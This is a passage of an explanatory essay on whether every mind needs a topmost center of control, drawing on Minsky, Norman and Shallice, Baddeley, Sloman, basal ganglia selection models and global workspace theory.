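# Must Every Mind Have a Topmost Center of Control?

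## What a topmost center of control would be

In *The Society of Mind*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1986) asked, "Must every mind contain some topmost center of control?" The question is whether one part of a mind must have the last word over all the rest. Philosophers had argued over it in other words since Plato, and it belongs to the philosophy of mind, cognitive science and the theory of choice. Minsky answered "Not necessarily" (section 3.2). His reason was that people settle some conflicts by appealing to a superior, but other conflicts never end and never stop troubling them.

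Minsky came to the question from engineering. In the late 1960s he and his colleague Seymour Papert built a robot at MIT that stacked children's blocks using a mechanical hand and a television camera. The robot needed hundreds of little programs, and they found that no single method ever worked well by itself. Minsky went on to describe minds as societies of small processes. The usual advice in artificial intelligence had been to build something more unified. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) quotes Allen Newell, another pioneer of the field, who wrote in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality" that carries one context everywhere. Describing a mind as a society requires explaining what happens when its members disagree, a problem that a single personality doesn't raise.

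### Builder and Wrecker

Minsky uses "agent" for any part or process of a mind that is simple enough to understand by itself. His running example is a child playing with blocks, in whom an agent named Builder makes towers. Builder only turns on three other agents: Begin, which picks a spot; Add, which puts on another block; and End, which stops the work once the tower is high enough. Add turns on Find, Get and Put, and so on down to the processes that move the fingers. Builder itself contains a few switches and no knowledge of towers, though someone watching from outside would see something that builds them. Minsky calls the whole assembly, described from outside, an "agency".

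Children also like to knock things down, so Minsky adds an agent named Wrecker. Suppose the tower has reached a height at which Wrecker would smash it and Builder would add another block. The two agents conflict because both outcomes can't happen. Play-with-Blocks, the higher agent that turned them both on, might settle the conflict. But Play-with-Blocks competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals under a still higher agent called Play, and Play competes with Eat and Sleep. A long conflict between lower agents also weakens the agent above them, under what Minsky calls the principle of noncompromise. Minsky asks whether this hierarchy has a topmost agent.

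### Controllers and their arrangement

Outside Minsky's own theory, this report uses the neutral word "part" for any process or subsystem inside a mind. A controller is a part that changes how other parts operate. For living things, the philosopher William Bechtel (2024) is more exact in *Hierarchy or Heterarchy of Mammalian Circadian Timekeepers?*, which distinguishes mechanisms that do the body's work, such as digesting food, from control mechanisms, which act on whatever is adjustable in the first kind. A part needs to do very little to count as a controller in this sense, so Builder and Add both count.

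An executive is a far more demanding thing: a controller that uses broad knowledge of goals and circumstances to decide what the other parts do. Minsky likens Builder to a high-level executive, because it does none of the physical work, and then takes most of the comparison back. Builder doesn't choose which agents get which jobs, doesn't plan ahead, and has no way to deal with accidents. It runs through fixed steps. So Builder controls without being an executive in the full sense. (Anyone who posits a real executive takes on the homunculus regress, the objection that an intelligent inner controller explains intelligence only by leaving its own intelligence unexplained.)

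A selector is a mechanism that compares the strengths of several competing demands and lets one through, without representing what they are about. If Builder's urge reached a selector at strength 0.6 and Wrecker's at 0.7, the selector would let Wrecker's through and the tower would come down, even though the selector had no information about the tower.

Controllers can be arranged in two basic ways. In a hierarchy, every part except the topmost has exactly one superior, so the diagram looks like an upside-down tree. In a heterarchy, parts can control one another in different directions, and none is above all the rest. The smallest heterarchy has two parts that control each other. In Minsky's example, the agents See and Move can each work for the other, so neither is the superior. To find out whether a scene holds two blocks or three, See may need Move to shift the front block aside, and Move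 may need See to check for obstacles on the way.

The technical sense of "heterarchy" comes from the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch (1945), in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*. He used it for preferences that run in a circle, A over B, B over C and C over A, so that no goal ranks highest. (Arbib points out in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values* that the dictionary meaning was rule by an alien.) Bechtel applies the word to mechanisms that control one another. A mind could be heterarchical in McCulloch's sense but not in Bechtel's, since one part could control all the others while its own preferences ran in a circle.

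"Hierarchy" is also ambiguous. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure*, a paper on brain evolution, distinguishes a hierarchy of control, in which higher units control lower ones, from a nested hierarchy, in which parts contain smaller parts. Every mind is at the top of its own nested hierarchy because it contains its parts, but that doesn't mean it has a topmost center of control.

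Many systems fall between the two diagrams. Bechtel and Huang (2022), in *Philosophy of Neuroscience*, describe a gradual move away from the pyramid. First the top controller lets lower ones act on their own, then commands start to skip levels or run sideways, and the single top disappears only at the last stage. So crossed lines of control in a brain or a program are not enough to show that it has no topmost center.

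### Five conditions

To be a topmost center of control, a part has to meet five conditions:

1. It is one part, and not the whole mind. (If "the whole mind" were an acceptable answer, every mind would have a top by definition.)
2. It lasts. The same part holds the position from one conflict to the next.
3. Any conflict can go to it, including a conflict between parts that normally have nothing to do with each other.
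4. Its decisions prevail, in that the other parts then act on them.
5. No other part inside the mind can overrule it. A parent who carries the child off to bed doesn't count, being outside.

Play nearly qualifies as a topmost center of control. Minsky calls it the "superior-in-chief" of the agents for blocks, dolls and animals, and within play it may meet every condition on the list. But Play can't settle a conflict between playing and eating, because it is one side of that conflict, and Sleep can take control away from it.

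A company with a chief executive looks like an easy case because disputes between departments can go up to one office, the office outlasts its holder, and its rulings bind. Whether it meets the fifth condition depends on the board. If the directors can reverse a decision or dismiss the person who made it, the board is the better candidate. The organization chart may also mislead, because the conditions concern what happens when a conflict arises, and a chart is poor evidence of that. Bechtel's example is the American university, whose chart is a pyramid running from department chairs through deans and a provost to a president. In practice, he observes, department chairs typically don't choose whom to hire, and they often get conflicting instructions from several administrators, which they have to reconcile themselves.

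A committee of three equals who vote is a harder case. No member qualifies as the topmost center, since the other two can outvote any one of them. The committee as a unit might still be the topmost center of a larger organization, because the conditions allow a top to have any number of parts. But if the committee itself is the mind, only the vote count is left to settle its disputes. Voting can be more accurate than any single member. Bechtel and Huang calculate that three independent voters who are each right 80% of the time will produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time.

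Whether a count of votes is a topmost center depends on what "decisions" means in the fourth condition. The count lasts, it accepts any dispute, and its result stands. But it is a selector, so it can't go against the stronger side. On the reading that makes the question worth asking, a topmost center must be able to rule for the weaker side, so the count isn't one. If any comparison of strengths is a decision, many more minds have a topmost center. Part of the disagreement over shared selectors is probably about the meaning of this word.

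A thermostat reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off. It is a controller with a built-in standard, much like the Watt governor that Bechtel and Huang discuss, which holds a steam engine at a fixed speed. It lasts, and in a simple heating system nothing overrules it. But it has no conflicts to settle, so it meets the third and fourth conditions only trivially. Adding a safety cutoff that shuts the furnace down when it gets too hot creates a conflict, which the cutoff always wins. The cutoff still isn't a topmost center of control, because it has a veto over only one matter and can't settle any others.

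### Four things that look like a top

A bottleneck, which many processes have to pass through one at a time, doesn't necessarily control them. The child's hand can hold only one block, so when Builder and Wrecker both need the hand, one has to wait, but the hand doesn't determine which. Being well connected doesn't show that something is at the top either. Bechtel grants that a cluster of cells in the hypothalamus that uses light to keep the body's daily time may be the central nexus in a network of bodily clocks, but he denies that this puts it at the top.

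Leadership can also move with the task. McCulloch and Kilmer, in *The Command and Control System of the Vertebrates*, ascribe "redundancy of potential command" to the core of the vertebrate nervous system, a string of similar modules in which having the needed information is what confers authority. Something similar happens among people. On an aircraft carrier, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority to suspend launches. In such a system some part may lead at every moment, and it doesn't follow that one part leads at all of them. (The case changes if some further part hands out the lead and can take it back. Carriers do have captains.)

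A third candidate is a mind's picture of itself, since most people feel that something inside them is in charge. Minsky calls such beliefs self-images and points out that people sometimes regard themselves as a single self and sometimes as many parts with different wishes. Bechtel and Huang borrow a story from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars to show how people could learn to report on their own minds without observing how those minds work. A scientist named Jones predicts people's behavior by supposing that they have inner thoughts. He then trains a man named Dick to report his own thoughts, correcting him until the reports fit what Jones infers from his behavior. Dick learns to report his decisions fluently without knowing how he does it. If ordinary self-knowledge is like Dick's, feelings of inner rule and inner division are equally weak evidence about whether a mind has a topmost center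 of control.

Unity of consciousness means that the sight of the falling blocks and the sound of the crash reach the child as one experience. A mind could have this unity with no part in charge of settling conflicts. Or a part could be in charge and do all its work unconsciously, which would suit Minsky's view that people are least aware of what their minds do best. Unity of behavior, by contrast, means acting as if from one consistent set of aims, whatever mechanism produces it, and a committee with good procedures can do that.

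### Three claims of different strength

"Minds have a topmost center" can mean that every possible mind has one, that every capable mind has one, or that human minds have one. The claim about every possible mind needs an argument from what a mind is, and even a very simple mind without a center would disprove it. Only a capable mind without a center would disprove the second claim, so testing it requires specifying how much capability is enough, such as pursuing many goals over a long time in unfamiliar conditions, and then examining what systems of that kind need. The claim about human minds is a matter for psychology and neuroscience, and it could be true by an accident of evolution even if no mind needs a topmost center.

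Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, describe a photosynthesizing bacterium in which a chemical clock raises the activity of about 170 genes at certain hours, while other mechanisms that respond to nutrients and toxins also act on its genes. On their account, these controllers make decisions without a central system above them, and this kind of decision-making is already cognition. Other theorists they cite reserve cognition for creatures with nervous systems. If Bechtel and Bich are right, and if cognition this minimal is enough for a mind, then the claim about every possible mind is false, but nothing follows about people. If humans turned out to have no topmost center of control, all three claims would be false, because humans are capable minds.

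When Minsky answers "Not necessarily," he denies only that every possible mind must have a topmost center of control, though the reason he gives comes from human life. He goes further in his glossary entry on the "Single-Agent Fallacy," where he rejects the idea that a person's thoughts and decisions originate in one center of control. That claim is about humans, so it needs human evidence.

These positions are much older than the terms now used for them. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato compared the soul to a charioteer with two winged horses, one obedient and one unruly. Readers usually take the charioteer to be reason, and he stays in control only by pulling hard on the reins. In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), Descartes named the pineal gland as the principal seat of the soul. He argued that the other parts of the brain come in pairs, but a person has only one thought of a thing at a time,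 so the double impressions from two eyes and two ears must meet somewhere. Strictly, this argument supports only a single meeting place, and the control comes from the soul he located there. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume compared the soul to a commonwealth, which stays the same commonwealth while its members and laws change. He was writing about what makes someone the same person over time, and a commonwealth may well have a government, but it doesn't need any one member to last, as a topmost center would have to.

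The modern views differ over what ends the conflict between Builder and Wrecker. On the executive view, a part that has information about towers, crashes and bedtime decides, and every mind needs such a part at the top. On the shared-selector view, a mind needs only a common place where the two urges meet and the stronger one prevails. On the remaining view, a mind needs neither, since control shifts as the parts act on one another, and some conflicts continue.

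## The case for an executive at the top

People who think a mind needs an executive at the top are usually concerned with two problems, which Bechtel and Huang call coherence and intelligence in *Philosophy of Neuroscience*. A creature with many controllers has to behave as one creature, and it has to behave sensibly in new situations. An executive seems to solve both, since it issues a single decision and has enough information to make a good one.

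Four arguments support this intuition. They start from the limits of the body, the number of goals a mind has, the failure of habits, and the need to pool information. Any of them could succeed without establishing a topmost center of control. An argument might show only that a mind needs a selector, or that it needs an occasional supervisor, meaning an executive that steps in when routine fails and otherwise leaves the parts alone. To justify answering yes to Minsky's question, an argument must show that a mind needs a standing ruler, one that meets all five conditions.

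### One body

A hand can't go up and down at the same time. In the early 1900s, the physiologist Charles Sherrington built much of his account of reflexes on such facts. Every reflex that uses a given muscle must reach it through the same motor nerve cells, which he called the final common path. If an itch calls for one movement of a leg and a painful prick calls for another, both signals converge on those cells, and the leg can make only one of the movements.

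Norman and Shallice (1980) take the point beyond single muscles in *Attention to Action*. A typist writing "very" can move fingers toward the v, e and y at the same time, but the v and r need the same finger, so one has to wait. Eating dinner in one place also rules out eating it somewhere else. The argument for an executive generalizes from such cases: any two parts of a mind may conflict over what the body does, the body can do only one of the two things, and so every such conflict must go to something that settles it.

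That last step doesn't follow. Sherrington did much of this work on dogs whose spinal cords he had cut off from their brains. In these dogs, a painful stimulus to the foot still makes the leg stop scratching and pull back. So circuits in the spinal cord can settle a conflict over a leg without the brain, let alone an executive. Conflicts also don't all have to be settled in the same place, because a clash over one finger can end without involving the feet. The one-body argument supports selectors, possibly many small ones.

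The dinner example is harder for a selector. If someone accepts two invitations on Monday, both for Friday evening, the plans don't require incompatible movements until Friday, when it is too late to settle the conflict well. To catch it on Monday, some part of the mind has to represent both plans and work out that they clash, which a selector can't do by comparing strengths.

### Many goals and limited attention

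In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, started from attention. He described the central nervous system as a serial processor, which works on one thing at a time but has to serve an organism with many needs in a world full of unpredictable threats and opportunities. He concluded that it requires two mechanisms. One ends work on a goal, so that no single goal can monopolize the processor. The other interrupts work when something urgent comes up, and Simon gave it the properties that people usually ascribe to emotion.

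Suppose a woman is preparing a lecture when she starts to feel hungry, and a little later she smells smoke. She could improve the lecture indefinitely, so without a mechanism for stopping she would never eat. She can finish a page before eating, but she needs to respond to the smoke immediately. A mind that took its goals strictly in turn would keep writing instead.

A list of goals ranked by urgency, together with an alarm, would meet both of Simon's requirements, and neither has to understand lectures or kitchens. So the argument supports a selector that keeps a queue. The alarm is a difficulty for anyone who wants a topmost center, because a part that can interrupt whatever is using the processor seems able to overrule the executive. A defender might answer that the smell of smoke only alerts the executive, and that the woman can still decide a neighbor is grilling and go back to her lecture.

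That answer works for slow alarms, but fast ones are different. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman describes alarm mechanisms that normally only monitor, but in an emergency simultaneously change what many other parts are doing, so that an animal freezes or flees. Reasoning would take too long, so they rely on quick pattern matching, which causes some false alarms. A higher part, such as an executive, can adjust beforehand how easily an alarm may interrupt, but once an alarm goes off, it takes control.

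Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, hold that people have many independent motivators, so nobody can explain a person's behavior by deriving every goal from one supreme goal. A mind without a supreme goal could still have a topmost controller, just as one judge can hear unrelated cases. Such a mind arguably needs a controller more. If eating and lecturing both served a single further goal, someone choosing between them could ask which serves it better at the moment. Without that shared goal, something else has to settle the choice.

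A little experimental evidence supports imposing an order on goals. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* reports that a hierarchical system outperformed fully parallel ones in a fast-changing simulated world with many conflicting goals. But the hierarchical system was reactive, meaning it responded to present conditions without planning, so the result supports hierarchy and gives no particular support to an executive.

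### When habits fail

The third argument draws on the familiar experience of trying to give up a habit. In their review *Neural dynamics of cognitive control*, Zhou, Cosme and colleagues (2025) put an idea of William James's into a formula. P is the strength of a person's propensities, such as habits and impulses, and I is the strength of their ideals. When I is smaller than P, the person follows the propensity unless they add an effort E large enough that I + E > P. If the ideal has strength 2 and the habit has strength 3, the effort must be greater than 1. According to this argument, something other than the habit has to supply that effort.

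Norman and Shallice's model describes where the effort comes from and what it does. Its basic unit is the schema, a stored routine for an action or part of one. A schema may be dormant in memory, activated (ready and competing for control), or selected (controlling what the person does). Large schemas activate smaller ones. For example, selecting the schema for driving a car activates schemas for steering, stopping and turning, and these activate others for braking, signaling and changing gear.

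Every activated schema has an activation value, a single number that depends on how strongly the larger schema has activated it, how well the present scene fits its trigger conditions, how it bears on the person's long-term motives, and whether the person is paying attention to it. Competing schemas inhibit one another, which widens any gap between their values. A schema takes control when its value exceeds its threshold. Norman and Shallice call this competition "contention scheduling", and it is a selector because it works on activation values alone.

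The model adds a supervisory attentional mechanism, which monitors the whole system and can raise or lower the activation of particular schemas. Norman and Shallice insist that this mechanism can't select a schema itself and affects the outcome only by changing the activation levels of the competing schemas.

A man's office lies to the left of a junction near his house, and his sister lives to the right. On Saturday he sets out to visit her. As he approaches the junction, two schemas are active, one for turning left and one for turning right. (The numbers here are illustrative, as Norman and Shallice give none.) The left turn gets 0.6 from the scene, where he has turned left hundreds of times, and 0.2 from the larger routine of driving to work, which sitting in the car has partly activated. The right turn gets 0.4 from his plan to see his sister and only 0.2 from the scene. The left turn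 therefore has more activation, 0.8 compared with 0.6.

The two schemas then inhibit each other. If each is reduced by half of the other's value, left drops to 0.5 and right to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.45, only the left turn is selected, and he heads for the office. If he had been paying attention, the supervisory mechanism might have added 0.4 to the right turn, bringing it to 1.0. After inhibition, right would have been at 0.6 and left at 0.3, and he would have turned right.

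The extra activation has to be present at the junction. Reminding himself at breakfast may not help, because a schema's activation returns to its normal value once attention moves on. If he is absorbed in a radio program as he reaches the turn, he heads for the office out of habit. A selected schema keeps running until it finishes unless something switches it off or blocks it, so he may realize his mistake halfway round the corner and complete the turn anyway. He then has to work out a route, because he has no routine for getting from the office road to his sister's house.

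Norman and Shallice collected real slips of this kind. One man went to his garage to drive to work and found that he had stopped to put on his boots and gardening jacket. One of the two psychologists had decided against another bite of a very rich cake, let his attention lapse for a moment, and ate it. They list five kinds of task that seem to need deliberate attention:

- planning and making decisions
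- troubleshooting
- actions that are new or poorly learned
- actions that are dangerous or technically difficult
- overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation

The drive to the sister's house belongs to the last kind until the wrong turn, and to troubleshooting afterward.

This is good support for an occasional supervisor but poor support for a standing ruler, partly for reasons that Norman and Shallice give themselves. Supervision is slow, forces a person to do things one after another, and makes skilled movement less smooth. People do better when they need less of it. In an experiment they cite, pianists played while doing a second task, and the only one whose performance didn't suffer was also the most competent. The others ran into moments of difficulty in the music and, on Norman and Shallice's reading, had to use attention to recover.

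The supervisor doesn't always prevail, either. If the triggers for a schema are strong enough, it wins even while the person is deliberately attending to something else. This is how the model explains why hearing one's own name disrupts concentration on a task. A defender could say that real rulers are sometimes disobeyed too, and that a supervisor still rules if it usually prevails. But most everyday conflicts are settled without the supervisor, as when the typist's fingers move from v to r.

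### The central executive in working memory

The best-known executive in psychology is the central executive, part of a model of working memory that the British psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. Working memory holds information while a person uses it, and the model divides it into several components. The phonological loop keeps speech sounds available by silent repetition, and the visuospatial sketchpad holds images and positions. The central executive directs attention and coordinates the other two. When someone multiplies 23 by 4 in their head, the loop can hold the numbers while the executive selects a method (four twenties, then four threes), keeps track of the current step and combines 80 and 12.

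Baddeley used the central executive to explain how people divide attention between two tasks, choose a strategy, and break out of a familiar sequence, which the memory stores in his model couldn't explain. At first he said little about how the executive worked. In 1986 he adopted Norman and Shallice's supervisory system as an account of it, and Lancaster University's short reference entry *Supervisory attentional system (SAS)* still draws the parallel between the two.

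One of his tasks shows why the two ideas fit together. He asked people to say letters of the alphabet in random order at a steady pace. This is hard because runs like A-B-C keep intruding. The sequences became less random when people had to go faster. In Norman and Shallice's terms, the alphabet is a strong schema that the supervisor has to keep suppressing, and the supervisor can intervene only so often in a given time.

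"Central" here means central to working memory. Baddeley didn't claim that the executive chooses between a career and a marriage, or that it can put a child to sleep against its will. He later divided its work into separate abilities, such as coordinating two tasks and switching between strategies, partly to answer the objection that he had put a little man in the head (the homunculus regress). So his theory supports an occasional supervisor of thinking, but its later form doesn't require that supervisor to be a single thing.

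### Bringing the information together

The fourth argument is probably the strongest. Norman and Shallice point out that contention scheduling can choose among schemas but can't integrate information across them. If someone is hungry and also has a letter to mail, contention scheduling can settle which need comes first. But to notice that a café is next door to the post office, some part of the mind has to have information about both errands at once. The best plan, doing both in one trip, is not one of the competing demands, so comparing their strengths could not select it. Norman and Shallice infer that people must have mechanisms that can access their various needs and abilities and build new schemas out of old ones.

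In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) makes a similar case by counting possible plans. If a plan has K steps and each step can be any of N kinds of action, there are about N to the power K possible plans, so ten kinds of action and six steps give a million. Trying them out in the world would be slow and often dangerous, so it is better to search for a plan internally. That requires a memory in which a mind can build temporary plans, compare them and discard most of them. Because the same equipment serves many different problems, it can't work on all of them at once. This is a reason to expect a shared workspace for planning, since sharing avoids duplicating equipment, but it doesn't rule out a mind with two.

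An experiment with children and adults, which the neuroscientist David Badre describes in *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control*, gives some evidence that people keep track of more than the strength of competing responses. The participants learned the rules of a game in which each cartoon character called for a left or a right button press. Before playing, they looked through the characters one by one, always pressing the right button to go on. They were slower to do this when the character would call for the left button in the game, even though they had not played it yet, and the effect was larger in children. Badre thinks the children put the rules into effect as soon as they heard them but had more trouble keeping the two tasks apart. Adults are apparently better at taking into account which task they are currently doing.

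This shows that capable minds need something richer than a selector, but not that they need a ruler. A part that draws on information from many sources, builds plans and tracks the situation is an executive by any reasonable standard, but it can have all the information without having final control. A government's statistical office, for example, may know more than any of the ministries and have no authority over them. In Norman and Shallice's own model, the part with the broadest information still has to act through the competition below it.

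Putting the information and the authority in one part also has drawbacks. Bechtel and Huang observe that in a strict pyramid, the chief executive has to acquire all the relevant information, and nothing new can start lower down. They add that information can spread without going to a chief. Hormones, for instance, carry information about the body's condition to many controllers at once.

### Sloman's layers

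Of these designs, Sloman's comes closest to having a controller at the top. He divides the control of a human-like mind into three layers. The reactive layer responds as soon as its triggering conditions hold. Parts of it may inhibit one another, but it can't lay out and evaluate alternative actions before acting. The deliberative layer can, because it contains the workspace for building plans. The third layer, which he calls meta-management, monitors the deliberative layer, evaluates its performance, and redirects it.

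A student who has spent half an hour on one exam question may still be producing new ideas for solving it. Deliberation is working normally, but on the wrong problem. Meta-management is the layer that detects the lost time and moves the student on to another question. Sloman says it should guard against, for example, spending a lot of time on problems that prove unsolvable and letting the pursuit of one goal interfere with others.

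Sloman gives an engineering reason for adding layers. A single controller that had to cope with every circumstance would be very complicated, so it is often simpler to build a modest controller and add a second mechanism that monitors it and adjusts it when it performs badly. The same reasoning could justify a third mechanism, a fourth and so on, but he thinks three layers may be enough because meta-management can also monitor itself.

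Sloman (2002), in *Architectures and the spaces they inhabit*, does not require a single locus of control. He describes AI programs of the early 1970s in which subsystems called on one another in no fixed order. People called these programs heterarchic, but only one thing happened at a time, so they had what he calls a "single, but changing locus of control". Such a locus would fail the condition that a topmost center must last. He contrasts these programs with designs in which many mechanisms run at once, and argues that such designs can be more robust because one mechanism can detect and make up for the failings of another.

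Sloman has also described a system with several monitors and none in charge. Catriona Kennedy, who worked with him at Birmingham, built software in which monitors watched a computer system for intruders and also watched one another. Any monitor could repair a damaged one by restoring its original code, so an intruder had to disable all of them at the same time to escape detection. Sloman doesn't claim that anything in nature works this way, but the software shows that monitors can oversee one another without the top-level overseer that oversight seems to require.

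Even in the layered design, the top layer has limits that a topmost controller shouldn't have. It may have no direct access to the details of the reactive layer, and the summaries it gets can be incomplete or misleading. Sloman compares this to senior management in a large organization. The alarms can also act before the top layer does. So his layers support a supervisor of deliberation, with a wider role than Norman and Shallice's. He also denies that there is one right architecture for intelligence, so he can't be claiming that every possible mind must have this one.

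### One executive, several or none

Researchers still disagree about how many executives there are. According to Badre, most think that people have cognitive control and that it is a collection of different abilities, though they don't agree on how many or which. Two camps reject this view. One holds that there is a single central system, and the other that control emerges from the whole network, with no area or group of areas devoted to it.

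Badre calls the single-system view a "zombie hypothesis" because it keeps coming back after experiments have apparently killed it. He blames this partly on how people test it. Researchers look for a difference between two kinds of control, and when they don't find one, the result seems to support a single system. But a sloppy experiment would also show no difference. He has more respect for the neuroscientist John Duncan's version, which made a positive prediction: the same set of brain areas should become active in any difficult task, whatever makes it difficult. Brain scans confirmed this, although later work divided those areas into at least two networks.

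Badre thinks those who deny that there is an executive mostly cast doubt on other people's evidence and have little positive evidence for their strongest claim. He leans toward the idea of several control networks. He describes cognitive control as what people need to organize thought and action toward a goal, particularly when the behavior isn't habitual or well learned. So even if Duncan is right that there is exactly one such system, that would fit a center that steps in occasionally better than one that is always in charge. Finding several systems wouldn't rule out a topmost center either, since one of them might control the rest.

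Zhou and colleagues treat control as something that a network of regions does together, with some regions contributing more than others, rather than trying to count executives. Their preferred tool, network control theory, uses the brain's wiring to estimate how much signaling, from where and when, would push the activity of the whole brain toward the pattern a task requires. They also show that the usual tasks and questionnaires for measuring self-control are only weakly related, based on 129 task measures and 64 questionnaire measures from 560 people. This is weak evidence against a single ability behind all of them, since tasks and questionnaires may measure different things.

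Zhou and colleagues also worry about the word "control" itself. Psychologists borrowed this way of talking about the mind from discussions of power and morality, with Plato's charioteer as the standard example, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the assumptions behind it have entered the definitions. A researcher who defines control as something one part does to others will naturally look for the part that does it. On their own graded account, some region will have the most influence over the rest, but several others acting against it can still outweigh it.

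## The case for a shared selector without a ruler

On the shared-selector view, rival demands still meet in a common place, but nothing there has to understand them or give orders. The executive's job is split into two parts, which are to keep an animal from doing incompatible things at once and to bring together information that different parts of its mind hold separately. Neuroscientists and psychologists have proposed the basal ganglia as the mechanism for the first and the global workspace for the second, and neither works by giving orders.

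### The basal ganglia as a selector

The basal ganglia are a group of connected cell clusters deep in the brain, and probably all vertebrates have some version of them. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, proposed that the main function of the basal ganglia is to settle conflicts over the muscles and other limited resources, such as attention. They imagine an animal that can eat, drink or flee, but only one at a time. The urgency of each behavior, which they call its salience, depends on the animal's surroundings (food in view, say) and its internal state. The animal should choose the most salient behavior, and even a faint sign of danger should usually interrupt a meal.

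On their account, selection has four steps:

1. Every action starts out blocked. The output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly, and this firing inhibits the areas through which commands reach the muscles.
2. Bids come in. Many systems in the brain can command an action. Each sends its command toward the muscles, and a branch of the same line carries a copy to the basal ganglia, where the strength of the signal serves as a bid.
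3. The strongest bid releases its own action by silencing the output cells that were blocking it.
4. A broader signal suppresses the rest. One cluster, the subthalamic nucleus, excites the output cells over a wide area. This signal arrives slightly before the release, so it also briefly pauses whatever the animal was doing.

If, for illustration, the bids are 0.5 for eating, 0.3 for drinking and 0.7 for fleeing, the animal flees. The system that made the winning bid supplies the instructions for running, and the basal ganglia only stop blocking them.

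Experiments on rats support this division of labor. When researchers used a drug to silence cells in the substantia nigra, one of the output clusters, the rats seemed unable to resist turning toward anything that touched their whiskers and trying to bite it. They could still coordinate head and mouth well enough to catch a moving object, so the skill of biting must lie elsewhere. The opposite fault, in which no action is released, leaves an animal almost motionless until something especially striking happens.

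A selector can only compare hunger with danger if both are measured on a common scale. Redgrave and colleagues point to a model in which the pattern of firing across a group of cells carries what a signal is about, while the overall intensity carries how important it is. A selector could then compare signals by intensity alone. A little evidence for this comes from the motor cortex of monkeys, where the strength of a group's response affected when the animal moved but not where.

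If an animal always acted on its strongest need, it would keep switching between behaviors. Suppose its hunger is 0.50 and its thirst is 0.49. A few mouthfuls reduce its hunger to 0.48, so it walks to the stream, takes a sip that reduces its thirst to 0.47, and walks back to eat. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that feedback in the circuit strengthens whichever behavior is under way. If this feedback added 0.1 to the strength of eating, the animal would keep eating until its hunger fell below 0.39, as if it had decided to finish its meal, even though no part of it had made a plan.

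*A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* reports that a simulation fitted to biological measurements selected among its inputs, even though its designers had not assumed that the circuit selects anything. This shows that the wiring is suited to selection, though not that selection is its main function. *Dysfunctions of the basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamo-cortical system produce motor tics in Tourette syndrome* treats selection as one influential hypothesis among several. Another is that these circuits compress information.

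### Counting the connections

An animal could also settle its conflicts without a central selector, if each behavior inhibited all the others directly. With n behaviors, this takes n(n−1) connections, since each behavior needs a connection to every other. A central selector takes only 2n, one in and one out for each behavior. So 20 behaviors need 380 connections without a selector and 40 with one, and adding a twenty-first takes 40 more without a selector and 2 more with one. Redgrave and colleagues, who credit the comparison to McFarland and to Snaith and Holland, argue that evolution should normally favor the design with fewer connections, because nerve activity uses so much energy.

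A shared selector needs fewer connections than direct inhibition only when there are more than three rivals. With three, both designs need six, and with two, direct inhibition needs fewer. The selector also has to compare the bids, and Redgrave and colleagues think it may do so by mutual inhibition among its own cells. Many of the 380 connections could therefore reappear inside it, although they would be much shorter. So the argument favors a hub for systems that lie far apart in the brain.

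A second engineering argument is modularity. If a separate device handles selection, evolution can improve that device without disturbing the circuits for chewing or running. In a network with no separate selector, a change to one behavior could upset the balance among all of them.

Neither argument singles out one selector. In a separate paper on the evolution of nervous systems, Prescott suggests that centralized selection may have been a "forced move" as brains grew, but he names the medial reticular formation, in the brainstem, alongside the basal ganglia. Separate contests for separate muscles could produce unwise combinations, such as walking forward while looking backward. Redgrave and colleagues therefore add higher levels of selection, which set the general course of action and make the lower-level actions that serve it more likely to win. They explicitly deny that the basal ganglia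 do all the selecting. A design that needs fewer connections isn't necessarily the only one possible, so the count of connections is better evidence about what large brains are likely to contain than about what every mind must have.

### The global workspace

Letting the strongest demand through doesn't solve a problem when no single part of the mind has the answer. For example, grammar alone doesn't settle whether the women in "old men and women" are old too, so a listener must also guess what the speaker meant. In *Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, the psychologist Baars (1988) proposed that minds handle such problems with a global workspace, a shared memory through which specialized processes exchange information.

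The idea came from computer programs. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay and its successor Hearsay-II to recognize speech. Speech sounds are often ambiguous by themselves, so separate specialists in sounds, words and grammar wrote their guesses on a common "blackboard" and responded to one another's. A specialist in words might propose "ship" for a stretch of noise, for example, and a specialist in grammar might then find that a noun fitted there. According to Baars, Hearsay could understand almost 1,000 words from any male speaker in a normally noisy room. (Hearsay-II did have a scheduler, which ranked the specialists waiting to run and picked the next one. It gave them no instructions about speech, but it needed more information than a bare comparison of strengths.)

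Baars compares the mind to an auditorium full of experts who share one blackboard. The experts, which represent unconscious processes, compete or form coalitions to write messages that everyone in the room can read. The messages represent conscious experiences. Nobody assigns the work, because each expert takes up whatever messages it can use.

A workspace could also find a plan that lets the hungry person both eat lunch and mail the letter. Once the errand reaches the workspace, a process that stores the layout of the street can add that there is a café next to the post office. A planning process can then propose doing both in one trip, but it has no authority to impose this plan, which must compete with the other proposals.

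Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues turned the workspace into a theory about the brain. They proposed that cells with long-distance connections, especially in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, broadcast a content widely once the activity representing it crosses a threshold and "ignites". *The conscious access hypothesis* (Baars, 2002) cites an experiment in which Dehaene's group flashed words and hid some of them by showing another image immediately afterward. The hidden words activated mainly the visual cortex. When people consciously saw the same words, parietal and frontal areas were also active.

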